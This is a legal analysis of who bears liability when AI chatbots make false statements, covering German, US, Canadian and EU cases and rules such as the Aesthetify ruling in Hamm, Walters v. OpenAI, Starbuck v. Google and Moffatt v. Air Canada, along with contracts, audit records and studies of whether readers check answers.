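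The Berlin account is the best judicial statement of the opposing view, and it conflicts with the Munich ruling on how readers understand an overview and how much control Google has over it. The conflict is narrower than it first appears, because EU trademark law required the perfume company to show that Google used the brand names in its own commercial communication, which is a stricter test than whether Google made a statement. The company also did not complain that Google had invented the imitations. The Berlin account makes sense when an overview passes on what websites contain, but it does not convincingly explain a claim that none of them contains. Grünecker nevertheless leans towards the Berlin account, partly because treating every answer as the provider's own could encourage companies to remove too much.

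Two German rulings from September 2025 had already come close to the Munich court's position. The regional court in Hamburg issued an interim order against xAI after its chatbot, Grok, falsely wrote on X that the campaign group Campact received tax money. The court attributed the post to xAI. A Frankfurt court rejected a surgeon's lawsuit against Google because the AI Overview was not false. According to the marketing news site PPC Land, the court accepted in principle that an incorrect overview could unlawfully obstruct a business.

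### Section 230 and generated text

In the United States, an AI company might try to rely on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which bars courts from treating an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of information that somebody else provided. If a user posts a lie about a neighbour on Facebook, the neighbour can sue the user but generally not Facebook, even if Facebook knew about the lie. This protection is stronger than that of German search engines because a complaint does not end it.

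But Section 230 covers only information from "another information content provider", and anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing information counts as its provider. A service can therefore be protected for only some of its content. In 2008 a federal appeals court applied this distinction to Roommates.com, a flat-sharing website. The site made users answer questions about their sex and sexual orientation, and the court held it partly responsible for the answers, but not for what users wrote in an open comments box.

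Eugene Volokh, an American law professor, applied the same distinction to chatbots in *Large Libel Models?* (2023). He had asked ChatGPT about a real person, and it invented a guilty plea and a quotation from the news agency Reuters, neither of which came from a website. Volokh concludes that Section 230 does not protect the company, because its own software created the accusation. Human writers learn their words from others and are still responsible for the sentences they make, which is one reply to the possible objection that the model learned all its words from other people's texts.

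The argument is less certain when the model stays close to its sources. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016), a man sued Google because a search result placed his name beside words about indecency with a child, which came from a different court case on the same page. A federal appeals court held that Section 230 protected Google. The result was misleading, but Google had only shown parts of somebody else's text. An AI company could argue that a model's summary is a longer version of such a result. The obvious reply is that a model, unlike a search excerpt, writes new words and can turn two unrelated facts into a single false claim, as happened in Munich.

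Peter Henderson, Tatsunori Hashimoto and Mark Lemley argue in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (2023) that AI companies should not have blanket immunity, but that whether Section 230 applies depends on how a system works. A system that finds and quotes a passage resembles a search engine, while one that invents an accusation does not, and many products fall in between. The three also warn that the distinctions courts draw will influence how companies design their systems. If quotation is protected and paraphrase is not, a company has a reason to quote more. This could reduce invention, but it would not stop a system from repeating false claims in the sources it quotes.

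US courts have had little opportunity to settle whether Section 230 protects AI-generated content. In a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that it might not, but the court did not rule on the question. In March 2026 a federal court declined to protect Meta under Section 230 in *Bouck v. Meta*. It later dismissed the case on another ground, which limits how much the ruling can help future claimants. Volokh's reading of the statute is the more natural one for invented statements, but no appeals court has yet confirmed it for a chatbot.

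### Fault after a warning

Even without Section 230, an American defamation claimant generally has to prove fault, a difficulty that the Munich publishers did not face. A private person usually has to show at least negligence, meaning a lack of reasonable care. A public figure has to show "actual malice", which means that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. A model has no legally recognised state of mind, and the people who built it have probably never seen the disputed sentence.

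Volokh's solution relies partly on notice. Once someone tells the company that its chatbot is spreading a particular falsehood, the company knows about it and may act with actual malice if it lets the chatbot continue. For falsehoods about private people, he suggests that the chatbot's design could be negligent. For example, a company could check whether a quotation exists before showing it to the user, which would have caught the fake Reuters quotation.

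*Starbuck v. Google* tests the argument about notice. Robby Starbuck, a filmmaker, journalist and activist, found in December 2023 that Google's chatbot Bard was falsely associating him with a white supremacist. He complained publicly on X, and a Google employee corresponded with him. Google later merged Bard into Gemini. In July and August 2025 Starbuck sent two letters that reached Google's legal department. His lawsuit concerns 22 later statements, dated between 14 August and 17 October 2025, including invented accusations of sexual assault and a false claim that he had shot a man in the leg. Google did not argue that any of them were true.

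In *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Google asked the Delaware Superior Court to dismiss the case before either side had gathered evidence, and the court refused on 24 July 2026 (Adams, 2026). At this stage, a Delaware judge has to assume that the complaint's factual allegations are true and ask only whether the claimant could possibly win. This low standard explains much of the opinion.

The first dispute was about publication, the requirement that somebody other than the claimant received the statement. Starbuck alleged that his children and colleagues had received such statements, and that two people had approached him about what Google's AI had told them. He also alleged that the AI's own output said it had given false statements about him to 2,843,917 users. Google replied that Starbuck could not accuse the AI of producing falsehoods and also rely on its output as evidence. Adams held that the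 figure might be right, since nobody had yet established what information the system could have about its users, and allowed the claim to proceed.

The figure is very weak evidence, because the model could easily have invented it unless Google had given it access to the records. The two people who approached Starbuck are more promising, because they can testify about what they read. His lawyer acknowledged at the hearing that he would eventually have to name them and that they would have to give evidence.

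To show fault, Starbuck relied mainly on the letters. They arrived before any of the 22 statements, but neither side had shown them to the court. Adams reasoned that the letters might have identified the same falsehoods and reached the people responsible for Gemini's answers, and that those people might then have done nothing. Proof of all this could support a finding of actual malice. Starbuck will need clear and convincing evidence that particular people at Google acted with actual malice, because knowledge somewhere in the company is not enough.

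This may be difficult because the 22 statements contain many different accusations, and Google would not learn from a letter about one invented crime that the model will invent another. Starbuck could answer that repeated warnings put Google on notice of a general problem with his name. The company could then have made the chatbot decline questions about his criminal record, for instance, without predicting the next false answer. A court might find it reckless to do nothing after several warnings, but Adams did not have to decide how specific a warning must be.

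Starbuck also alleged that Google's AI had admitted to a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives disliked. Google responded that manipulative prompts had produced this answer. The argument about induced answers therefore applied to the AI's supposed confession, not to the 22 accusations themselves. Adams refused to assume manipulation without evidence and even allowed that the AI might have understood its own design and reported it accurately. That is very generous to Starbuck, because language models readily produce plausible accounts of their own workings, and a confession that follows a leading question is hardly more reliable than an answer to a question with a false premise.

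Google also argued that it warns users about errors, citing *Walters v. OpenAI*, a Georgia case that OpenAI won after the parties had gathered evidence. Adams put off deciding on the warnings because the court did not know what they contained or who had seen them. He also held that Starbuck's account of his fear of attack was enough to allege harm at this stage, even if the law of Tennessee, where Starbuck lives, required him to allege actual damage.

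The decision therefore allows Starbuck to look for evidence but does not establish that Google defamed him. It also leaves open whether AI output can be defamatory, because Google accepted that point for the purposes of its motion and Adams took no position on it. Section 230 does not appear in the opinion. Google can still dispute who received the statements, what its staff knew and whether its warnings should have changed how readers understood the answers.

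Another case could provide better evidence of financial harm. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google in 2025 over an AI Overview that falsely reported that the state's attorney general had sued the company over its sales practices. Wolf River says that customers cancelled contracts after reading the false claim on Google. The case began with a dispute over whether a state or a federal court should hear it. If the courts treat Wolf River as a private claimant, it would probably have to show only negligence, which may put it in a better position than Starbuck.

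### How far the argument reaches

The case for liability is strongest when a company's model generates a false and damaging claim about an identifiable person and presents it as an answer, and the company doesn't correct it after a complaint. The victim has nobody else to sue, and the company can investigate the error more easily than anyone else. The case is weaker when the model accurately repeats a false source. Liability also does little about falsehoods whose harm is spread across the public, because they rarely give anyone grounds to sue.

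The case for liability is also weaker when the developer does not run the product. The Munich court held Google responsible because Google had introduced the AI, offered it to users and controlled its algorithms. In the eye clinic's case, the developer, the integrator and the clinic divide these roles, so the Munich court's reasoning does not support holding the developer alone responsible.

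## The case for liability of the business that deploys the model

A patient who gets an infection after following the eye clinic's chatbot has probably never heard of the integrator or the developer. The patient chose the clinic and read the answer on the clinic's own website, so supporters of deployer liability conclude that the clinic should be liable for that answer. A clinic is responsible if its receptionist tells a patient to wait one week instead of four, and they see no reason for that to change when software replaces the receptionist. Exempting the clinic would also reward businesses for automating the conversations in which mistakes do the most harm.

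The clinic also knows the right answer, which no developer could know, and it decides whether a chatbot should discuss aftercare at all. It saves staff time or gains patients by using one. The patient can sue the clinic without first finding out which of three companies caused the error, which would be hard because the companies hold the evidence and each can blame the others.

### Two doctors and three false titles

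Aesthetify, a company in the German town of Recklinghausen, sells beauty treatments such as Botox injections. Its managing directors are two doctors who appear in public as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick. Neither is a *Facharzt*, the German title for a doctor who has completed recognised specialist training and passed an examination.

On 3 April 2025 somebody asked the chatbot on Aesthetify's website whether the two doctors were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, and it answered yes. When asked which specialist title they held, it replied "aesthetic medicine". When asked whether they were specialists at all, it replied that they were specialists in "aesthetic treatments". Neither doctor had the training for the first title, and the other two titles do not exist. Each answer ended with an offer to book an appointment.

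A consumer association, Verbraucherzentrale NRW, sent Aesthetify a formal warning a week later. The company switched the chatbot off and had an instruction added for the model to answer neutrally whenever a question contained the word "Facharzt", along with a filter that suppressed the word in finished answers. It admitted that the original answers were wrong and called them a regrettable technical oversight, but it refused to pay €260 for the warning or to sign a binding promise not to repeat them.

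On 12 May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm decided the case, 4 UKl 3/25, entirely in the association's favour. It prohibited the three statements, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach, and ordered Aesthetify to pay the €260. No patient had to come forward, because German law lets registered consumer associations sue over misleading commercial statements. Deployer liability can therefore cover some falsehoods that have no individual victim. But the statement must be connected with selling something, so such a suit would probably fail over a general chatbot's false answer about an election.

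### How the court inferred control

Aesthetify said it had hired another firm, Curia Consulting, to develop, configure and train the chatbot. It said Curia had used only Aesthetify's website texts and frequently asked questions. The association could not confirm this, but both sides agreed that the website had never called the directors specialists. The website had at some point advertised other doctors at the company, some of whom had since left, as specialists in plastic surgery or dermatology. The chatbot may have attached their titles to the wrong people, but nobody established this.

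Aesthetify argued in its defence that nobody could tell whether the wording of the questions, the training data or missing safeguards had caused the answers, so the answers were not its own conduct. The court replied that a business can act through software. Germany's Federal Court of Justice had held the same in 2021 about a program that assembled contracts from customers' replies. People had written that program's building blocks in advance, which may distinguish it from a chatbot, but as with a chatbot's answers, no person approved the individual contracts.

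The court then had to decide whether Aesthetify had enough influence over the chatbot. Aesthetify itself had said that the chatbot worked autonomously within the limits set for it. The new instruction and the filter changed those limits, and the false answers stopped. The court concluded from this that Aesthetify had been able to determine how the chatbot dealt with questions about titles, even though nobody at the company had chosen the individual words. It did not matter that Curia had done the technical work, because German unfair competition law makes a business answer for the contractors it uses.

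The inference is convincing as proof that Aesthetify could control what the chatbot said about a known topic. The court also held, as an alternative ground for its decision, that Aesthetify could have prevented the error before anyone noticed it. The inference is less convincing as proof of that, because a company can block almost any error once somebody has reported it. The filter also blocked a word, not a falsehood, so it would presumably stop the chatbot from correctly calling another doctor a specialist.

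The error in Hamm was easy to foresee because people considering cosmetic procedures want to know about the doctor's training. The court also expected particular care from healthcare businesses. It did not decide whether a company is also liable for replies that a user provokes with a leading question, so a case in which a chatbot accepts a false premise may end differently.

The main ground did not require foresight, because the judges treated the answers as Aesthetify's own breach rather than a failure to supervise somebody else. The law firm Härting explains that an AI system is not a third party, so the special duties of care for businesses that enable other people's breaches were irrelevant. Marian Klingebiel of the firm Unverzagt Law, whose analysis appears in Eckert's *Liability for AI* (2026), takes the ruling to mean that whoever uses a chatbot on its site bears the risk of hallucination,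 and suggests that the principle may extend to data protection and consumer contracts. That would be a considerable extension, because the court only ordered Aesthetify to stop making three statements. Paying damages is much more burdensome, and German law usually requires fault before a court awards them.

Finally, Aesthetify argued that customers know chatbots make mistakes and would check the doctors' profiles. The judges answered that many customers trust a computer's answer more than a person's, and that Aesthetify would be unlikely to have installed a chatbot if its customers distrusted chatbots. They cited no evidence about how much people trust chatbots, but their point about Aesthetify's choice is good. The Munich court rejected a similar argument from Google two weeks later.

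The Hamm court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice because the question of attribution was new. *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026), a case summary by the international law firm CMS, lists the judgment as not final as of June 2026. The Federal Court of Justice could still reject the Hamm court's reasoning, including its inference of control from the repair.

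### A bereavement fare in British Columbia

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario in November 2022, and Moffatt looked for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto on Air Canada's website the same day. According to the airline's chatbot, customers who had already travelled could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The chatbot's reply linked to a page on which Air Canada ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt booked flights in both directions and applied within a week. Air Canada later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but did not refund the difference in fare.

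In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, Rivers (2024) of British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal decided the dispute as a case of negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that it carelessly made an untrue or misleading statement, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement and lost money. The airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was part of the website. Air Canada could not explain why customers should have to check one part of its website against another.

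Rivers awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. The fares, taxes and charges listed in the decision give a difference of C$670.88, so the tribunal seems to have made two ten-dollar mistakes in the airline's favour.

Both decisions reject the idea that a chatbot is separate from the business that deploys it, but Moffatt had to prove carelessness, reliance and a loss, while the association in Hamm did not have to prove any of these. Rivers had very little evidence for finding Air Canada careless. The airline did not describe how the chatbot worked or how it had tested it, and the finding rests mostly on the chatbot contradicting the airline's own webpage. A company that could show thorough testing might have a better defence.

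The chatbot may not have used a language model, since Moffatt consulted it a few weeks before the release of ChatGPT. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v Air Canada a misrepresentation by an AI chatbot*, calls the decision an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools. The decision also comes from a tribunal for small claims of up to C$5,000, as Lerners LLP's *It was my chatbot not me* points out. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) nevertheless identifies signs of a trend towards treating companies as, in effect, strictly liable (liable without fault) for what their website chatbots tell customers. Hamm supports that reading for orders to stop a statement, but Rivers applied a negligence test.

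### What deployers cannot inspect

Deployers reply that they can restrict a chatbot but cannot repair it. The eye clinic, for example, cannot access the model's internal workings or retrain it. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a review of 122 studies on accountability for language models, describes how developers keep changing models and their safety layers after release, while downstream businesses change the documents and instructions. Härting, who writes practical advice for businesses, adds that hardly anyone setting up a chatbot can foresee every answer, so the company may learn of a breach only from the faulty answer.

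This limit is real, but businesses regularly answer for products they could not have made or examined. A restaurant is responsible to a diner for a contaminated ingredient, even if only a laboratory could have found the contamination. Eckert lists three duties a company can fulfil without examining the model's internals: choosing the tool carefully, organising its use and monitoring its output. The clinic could also pass every question about aftercare to a nurse.

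The objection does show that the deployer should not always bear the final cost. The patient can recover damages from the clinic first, and the clinic can then try to recover the money from whoever caused the error. This protects the patient without assuming that the clinic was at fault, but it requires a way to divide the loss among the companies.

### Three ways to divide the loss

Three tests for liability are who controls the system, who can prevent the error most cheaply, and who profits from the system. The second comes from the economic analysis of law. The third applies because a company that takes the gains from an activity can also be expected to pay for its accidents. The table applies these tests to the facts in Hamm. The judgment does not name the developer of the underlying model, so the last column describes what a developer in that position would usually do.

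| Test | Aesthetify (deployer) | Curia Consulting (integrator) | Developer of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Could switch the chatbot off or order changes | Set up the documents and configuration | Determined how readily the model invents facts |
| Cheapest prevention | Knew that its directors had no specialist title, and that patients would ask | Could test obvious questions and add a safeguard before launch | Could reduce invention for all its customers, but knew nothing about these doctors |
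| Profit | Gained if a false title led to a booking | Probably earned a fee for the work | Probably earned the same from true and false answers |

The test of control does not identify a single responsible party. Aesthetify had the authority, Curia handled the configuration, and the developer had shaped the model's general behaviour. The Hamm court did not have to choose among them, because it was deciding only whether Aesthetify had enough control to be responsible to consumers.

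If liability falls on the party that could most easily have prevented the error, the case is clearest against Curia, provided that Aesthetify told it how serious a mistake about titles is in this trade. Curia could not be expected to know that otherwise. But an experienced integrator should know that models invent biographical details, and asking a clinic's chatbot about its doctors takes a few minutes. If liability falls on the party that stood to profit, the case is against Aesthetify, because the false answers made its directors look better qualified and offered an appointment in the next sentence.

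The result also depends on how many businesses have the same problem. Suppose that 5,000 clinics use the same model and that a safeguard costs each of them €100, or €500,000 in total. If the developer could train the model to abstain from such questions for €200,000, it could prevent the error for less, even though the safeguard seems cheap to each clinic. Courts that consider one lawsuit at a time can therefore put too little pressure on developers.

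In its alternative reasoning, the Hamm court drew on criteria similar to two of the tests when it explained that the precautions a business must take depend on the size of the danger, the interest at stake, the business's own economic interest and the effort required. Prevention is the best guide for dividing the final loss, because it places the cost where it is most likely to change behaviour. Profit is a better reason for making the deployer pay the customer first. A business that gains from a chatbot can insure against its errors and include the premium in its prices, although its profit does not show who made the mistake.

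### What the contracts do with the risk

Contracts often settle who is liable before anyone applies a test, and developers' standard terms tend to leave the risk of false outputs with the customer. Anthropic's 2025 commercial terms made business customers responsible for deciding whether outputs suited their purposes, and required them to warn their own users not to rely on factual claims without checking them. In its 2023 business terms, OpenAI promised to cover customers' losses from claims that its service infringed intellectual property, but made no similar promise for false statements. The terms also capped OpenAI's liability at what the customer had paid in the previous twelve months.

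A small deployer can recover very little under a cap like this. If the eye clinic paid €200 a month for access to the model and a patient won €30,000, the clinic could recover at most €2,400, and only if it proved that the developer had broken the contract. The clinic usually buys from an integrator, whose own terms may add another cap. A large bank can negotiate better terms, but a four-doctor clinic will normally have to accept the standard ones.

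The warning to users does not solve the problem either, because the court in Hamm refused to assume that customers check a chatbot's answers. A deployer might therefore follow the developer's terms exactly and still be liable to those customers. This gives developers less reason to improve their models than the test of cheapest prevention would suggest. They still have a commercial reason, since deployers that keep losing cases may change suppliers.

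Contracts bind only the companies that sign them, so they do not stop a patient from suing the developer directly if the law allows it. According to DLA Piper, a 2025 California law, AB 316, prevents anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system alleged to have caused harm from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Defendants may still dispute causation and foreseeability or argue that another party was partly at fault, so the law does not settle how they divide the loss.

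### Records for tracing an error

To recover its money, a deployer has to show where the error arose. Aesthetify could not say whether its chatbot had failed because of the question, the training or the safeguards. Although this did not affect the consumer association's case, it would matter a great deal in a claim against Curia or the developer.

Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, give the example of an imaginary bank whose chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. Months later, the bank needs to know which version of the model was running, which instructions and settings were active, who had approved them and whether anyone had made an emergency change. They observe that companies often have such information scattered across configuration files, software logs and emails. They propose a single chronological record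 that shows whether anyone has altered it. This protection is useful because every company in the supply chain has a reason to alter its records once a dispute begins.

For a case like Hamm, the following records would matter most.

| Record | What it could show |
|---|---|
| The exact question and answer, with the time | Whether the user led the chatbot towards the false title |
| The model's name and version | Whether the error began with an update by the developer |
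| The passages the search found, and the version of the document collection | Whether the model received text about another doctor's title |
| The instructions, settings and filters | Whether the integrator had left out or removed a safeguard |
| Tests, approvals and later changes | Who knew of the risk and decided to launch anyway |

With these records, an investigator can repeat the question and change one thing at a time. If the false title disappears once the search supplies the doctors' correct profiles, the retrieval is the likely cause. If the passages were already correct and another model answers correctly from them, the original model is the likely cause. If a short instruction prevents the error in both models, the configuration was at least part of the problem. The investigator has to run each version many times, because a model can give different answers to the same question.

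More than one part can fail at once. A search may supply a confusing passage that a better search would have left out, and the model may then misread it. In that case, the records support dividing the loss between companies. The records can be incomplete, however. Chaturvedi and colleagues found no standard format for recording the model version, instructions, retrieved passages and settings behind each answer. They also warn that a log records how a system produced an answer but does not establish whether the answer was correct. A deployer would therefore be wise to require such records in its contract with the integrator, and to require the developer to give notice when the model changes.

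### Roles and remedies in European law

The EU's AI Act defines a "provider" as whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A "deployer" is anyone who uses a system under its own authority for more than private purposes. Aesthetify commissioned a chatbot and offered it on its own website, so it may well count as both. The company that trained the underlying model has separate duties as the provider of a general-purpose model, including giving technical information to firms that build on it.

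The act assigns duties according to these roles, but it does not establish who must compensate a customer. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make compensation claims easier. It would have allowed courts to order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some circumstances, to presume that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's output. The Commission announced in 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, so claimants who have lost money or reputation still depend mainly on the law of each member state.

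The new Product Liability Directive is more useful to people who suffer physical harm. It covers products that companies put on the market from 9 December 2026, and it expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but not that the company was careless. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

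The directive is aimed at manufacturers, not businesses that merely use a product. But a company that has a product made for it, or sells it under its own name, can count as the manufacturer, and the maker of a defective component can be liable too. A patient might therefore have a claim against the integrator, the developer and possibly the clinic, and could recover the full amount from any company that is liable. None of them could exclude that liability to the patient by contract.

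Whether a false answer counts as a defect is less certain. According to the directive's introductory text, information is not a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled under the old directive that a newspaper was not a defective product, although its health column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A chatbot that accurately repeats an old leaflet resembles that newspaper. A claim would have a better chance if the chatbot invented a waiting time, which looks more like a software malfunction, but the courts have not yet decided the point.

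The directive also excludes purely financial losses and damage to reputation, so it would not cover Moffatt's fare or the accusations against the publishers in Munich. The case in Hamm did not require proof of harm. The directive does cover death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of data, except for property or data used only for professional purposes. The eye clinic's patient could therefore claim for the infection.

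## The case for narrow liability

Supporters of narrow liability accept that chatbots produce falsehoods, but they doubt that the public would gain from making companies pay for them. A chatbot's answer normally reaches one person, who asked for it, has seen a warning that it may be wrong and can look the matter up. No developer can remove every error, so a company that had to pay for each one would protect itself by answering fewer questions. People would lose many correct answers along with the false ones. On this view, readers should check what matters to them, and the law should allow claims only when a company ignored a known falsehood and somebody suffered a real loss.

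### A journalist, a link and an invented lawsuit

Narrow liability has its clearest judicial support in *Walters v. OpenAI*, which a Georgia court decided in May 2025. Frederick Riehl edited AmmoLand.com, a news site about gun rights, and sat on the board of the Second Amendment Foundation, a campaign group. On 3 May 2023 the foundation sued the attorney general of Washington State, and Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise the complaint. According to OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024), he first pasted in sections of the complaint and received an accurate summary.

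Riehl then opened a new conversation and entered only a link. ChatGPT replied that it had no access to the internet and could not read documents. He entered the link alone again and got a summary of a different lawsuit, about embezzlement by an unnamed treasurer of the foundation. When he asked once more whether it could read the link, ChatGPT answered yes and named the treasurer as Mark Walters, a radio host and an old friend of Riehl's. Walters had never been the treasurer, and the foundation had not sued him.

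Riehl searched online for the accusation and found nothing. The case number ChatGPT had given him belonged to an unrelated case. He then called the head of the foundation, Alan Gottlieb, who told him the story was made up. All this took about 90 minutes, and Riehl published none of it. The next day he and Walters each entered the same prompts word for word, but the accusation did not reappear.

Riehl had received several warnings. One appeared when users signed up or logged in, and the terms of use, which he had accepted twice, advised users to check the output. Throughout the conversation, a line below the text box read that ChatGPT "may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts". He had also used the chatbot for months and had already seen answers he called "flat-out fictional".

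The parties disagreed about what Riehl believed. OpenAI quoted his testimony that he knew at once that the summary was wrong. Walters (2025), in *Plaintiff's Brief in Opposition to Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment*, quoted other parts of the testimony, where Riehl called the text "very convincing" and said he had been "clearly suspecting Mark Walters" before he spoke to Gottlieb. Both accounts may be accurate, because Riehl knew that the answer did not describe the complaint he had linked to but seems to have wondered whether ChatGPT had found another one.

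### Three grounds for judgment

Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI without a trial, on three independent grounds. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* (2025), a post on Eric Goldman's blog, quotes the order at length.

- **No statement of fact.** A statement is defamatory in Georgia only if a reader could reasonably take it to describe actual facts about the person. Cason held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position, with his experience and the warnings he had received, would not have believed the answer without trying to verify it.
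- **No fault.** Walters argued that it was negligent to release a chatbot that OpenAI knew would invent things. Cason replied that this would make the company liable for every error, however careful it had been. Walters had no evidence of what a careful publisher would have done differently, and he did not challenge OpenAI's expert, who described its efforts against such errors as "industry-leading". Cason also classed him as a public figure, so he had to prove actual malice.
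- **No damages.** Walters conceded that he had suffered no actual loss. He could not get punitive damages because he had never asked for a retraction. Georgia courts can sometimes presume damage to a reputation, but on a matter of public concern this again required actual malice.

Because each ground was sufficient, a future claimant would have to overcome all three. The table gives the likely effect of changing the facts.

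| Change to the facts | Statement of fact | Fault | Damages |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reader had no documents to compare and believed the accusation | Much weaker, since OpenAI could rely only on general warnings | Unaffected | Unaffected unless the reader acted on it |
| A radio station believed it and dropped Walters's show | Much weaker | Unaffected | Fails, because Walters could prove a loss |
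| OpenAI had known about this falsehood and done nothing | Unaffected | Much weaker | Could fail, because proof of malice would allow presumed damages |
| Walters was a private person and had an expert on safer designs | Unaffected | Weaker, because he would need to prove only negligence | Unaffected |

The warnings attracted the most attention of the ruling's grounds, but they are also the ground that depends most on Riehl himself. A year after the ruling, Nataly Tedone, a lawyer writing for the media law site Inforrm, suggested that as people come to trust chatbots more, it may become harder to assume that users doubt them. The ground based on fault would protect companies in many more cases, but it rested partly on Walters's failure to produce evidence. Goldman, a law professor, thinks the lawsuit was so weak that its lessons are limited. He also points out that OpenAI is large enough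 to set the industry standard by which a court would judge it.

*Outcome in Precedent-Setting Libel Case Against OpenAI is Good Public Policy* (2025), from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, welcomes the ruling's incentives for companies to warn users and reduce errors, and for journalists to verify what chatbots tell them. But a warning costs a company almost nothing, while better accuracy is expensive. If courts give too much weight to warnings, companies may add more of them without making their answers more accurate.

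### What a warning can excuse

Volokh, who argued that Section 230 does not protect invented accusations, also argues that a general warning cannot defeat a claim. In *Large Libel Models*, a post on The Volokh Conspiracy drawn from his 2023 article, he observes that a newspaper could not call a man a child molester and escape liability by adding that the report might be inaccurate. American law generally holds people liable for repeating an accusation even if they say they don't believe it. Labeling the output as fiction might defeat a claim, but companies promote their chatbots as broadly reliable, and few people would want a research tool whose output was labeled fiction.

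Walters made a similar point in his brief by comparing ChatGPT to a neighbourhood gossip who begins every story by saying it may not be true. He also argued that the warnings counted against OpenAI, because a company that keeps telling people its product is unreliable knows that it is spreading falsehoods. Cason required evidence that OpenAI knew the particular answer was probably false, not just that its system sometimes makes mistakes.

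Volokh adds that users who accept a company's terms may give up some of their own rights, but not other people's. This is the main weakness in the argument that readers should check a chatbot's answers themselves. An investor who loses money after relying on a chatbot was warned and could have verified the answer. Walters was not part of the conversation, so he received no warning and had no chance to check the answer, and his reputation depended on how careful Riehl was.

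### Whether readers check

In The Volokh Conspiracy's *The First Stab Theory*, Volokh describes what may be the strongest argument for the opposing view, immunity. It holds that an AI answer is a useful first attempt that helps people investigate further. The law already protects some tentative accusations for this reason. A person who suspects that a neighbour is beating his children can generally tell the police without fear of a lawsuit, because the police will investigate before they act. If readers also checked chatbots' answers before acting on them, a false answer would do little damage.

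Studies from 2025 and 2026 suggest that readers check references only some of the time. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 undergraduates to use nine AI systems and judge the accuracy of the answers. They recorded how often the students hovered over a reference or clicked on it, and both rates were below 25 per cent for every system. ChatGPT had the highest engagement, at about 22 per cent for hovering and 12 per cent for clicking. The students still mostly rated their satisfaction with the systems above four out of five. The sample is tiny, and tracking the mouse doesn't capture students who only read the name of a source. But these students were told to judge accuracy, so people at home may well check less.

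People describe themselves as somewhat more careful. In a survey for *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), respondents averaged 3.41 when asked whether they often double-check AI answers, on a scale where about 3 was neutral. They averaged a nearly neutral 3.10 on whether they assume answers are accurate unless proven otherwise. About 39 per cent said high stakes prompted them to check.

Checking also seems to depend more on the person than on the question. *The Decision to Verify* (2026), which tracked whether participants consulted other sources, found that some tended to verify answers and others did not, regardless of the context. People who trusted the chatbot more were less likely to verify. Those who understood chatbots better did not check more often, but they gave more accurate answers when the chatbot was wrong. This suggests that public education may not make readers check more,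 though it could still help them judge what they find.

Links to sources may reassure readers who never open them. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025) found that people trusted answers more when they had citations, but that those who inspected the citations tended to trust the answers less. Sceptical people may be more likely to check, so the finding does not prove that checking lowered their trust. The evidence on warnings is weaker. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) reports that disclaimers were ineffective even among 52 mostly young, highly educated and technically literate respondents, but the study relied on respondents' own ratings and did not measure whether they had noticed the disclaimer.

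Courts applying a standard of reasonableness could expect more care than the average reader takes. But these results make it hard to presume that a warned reader will check. They fit better with Cason's narrower finding about an experienced user who did check.

The survey result about high stakes seems to support the case for narrow liability, since it suggests that people verify what matters. Volokh replies that an answer may matter little to the reader but a great deal to the person it describes. He imagines a search that regularly produces a false report that a Dr. Jane Schmane has committed malpractice. Prospective patients have no reason to investigate, because there are plenty of other doctors and they lose almost nothing by choosing one. Together, their decisions could ruin her practice.

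The argument that a falsehood does little harm when its only reader doubts it is therefore sound for Riehl's conversation, but not for a falsehood that many users receive separately. English law makes a similar distinction, because the Defamation Act 2013 requires serious harm to a reputation. Tedone expects that a claimant in England would struggle if the only reader had disbelieved the statement. Dr. Schmane, by contrast, might be unable to show how many people had read the accusation, because chatbot answers vary from user to user.

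### Errors that no developer can remove

In OpenAI's brief, the company's expert called it "nearly impossible" to predict and prevent every error a language model might make. The expert said that checking each answer before the user sees it would destroy the main benefit of a system that writes new text within seconds. Lidsky and Daves (2025) start from a similar premise in *Inevitable Errors*. They argue that defamation law has always allowed for certain human failings and should give AI "breathing space" too, partly because some hallucinations are desirable.

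To qualify for the protection they propose, companies would have to warn users how common hallucinations are, which is more than the usual notice that a chatbot can make mistakes. They would also have to keep search records for a limited time, so that someone like Dr. Schmane could learn how far a falsehood had spread. A company that did both would count as a distributor. American law generally holds distributors, such as bookshops, liable only if they knew or had reason to know that they were passing on a defamatory statement. The proposal may prove influential because Lidsky is a co-reporter for the American Law Institute's new restatement of defamation law (The Volokh Conspiracy, *Free Speech Unmuted*, 2025).

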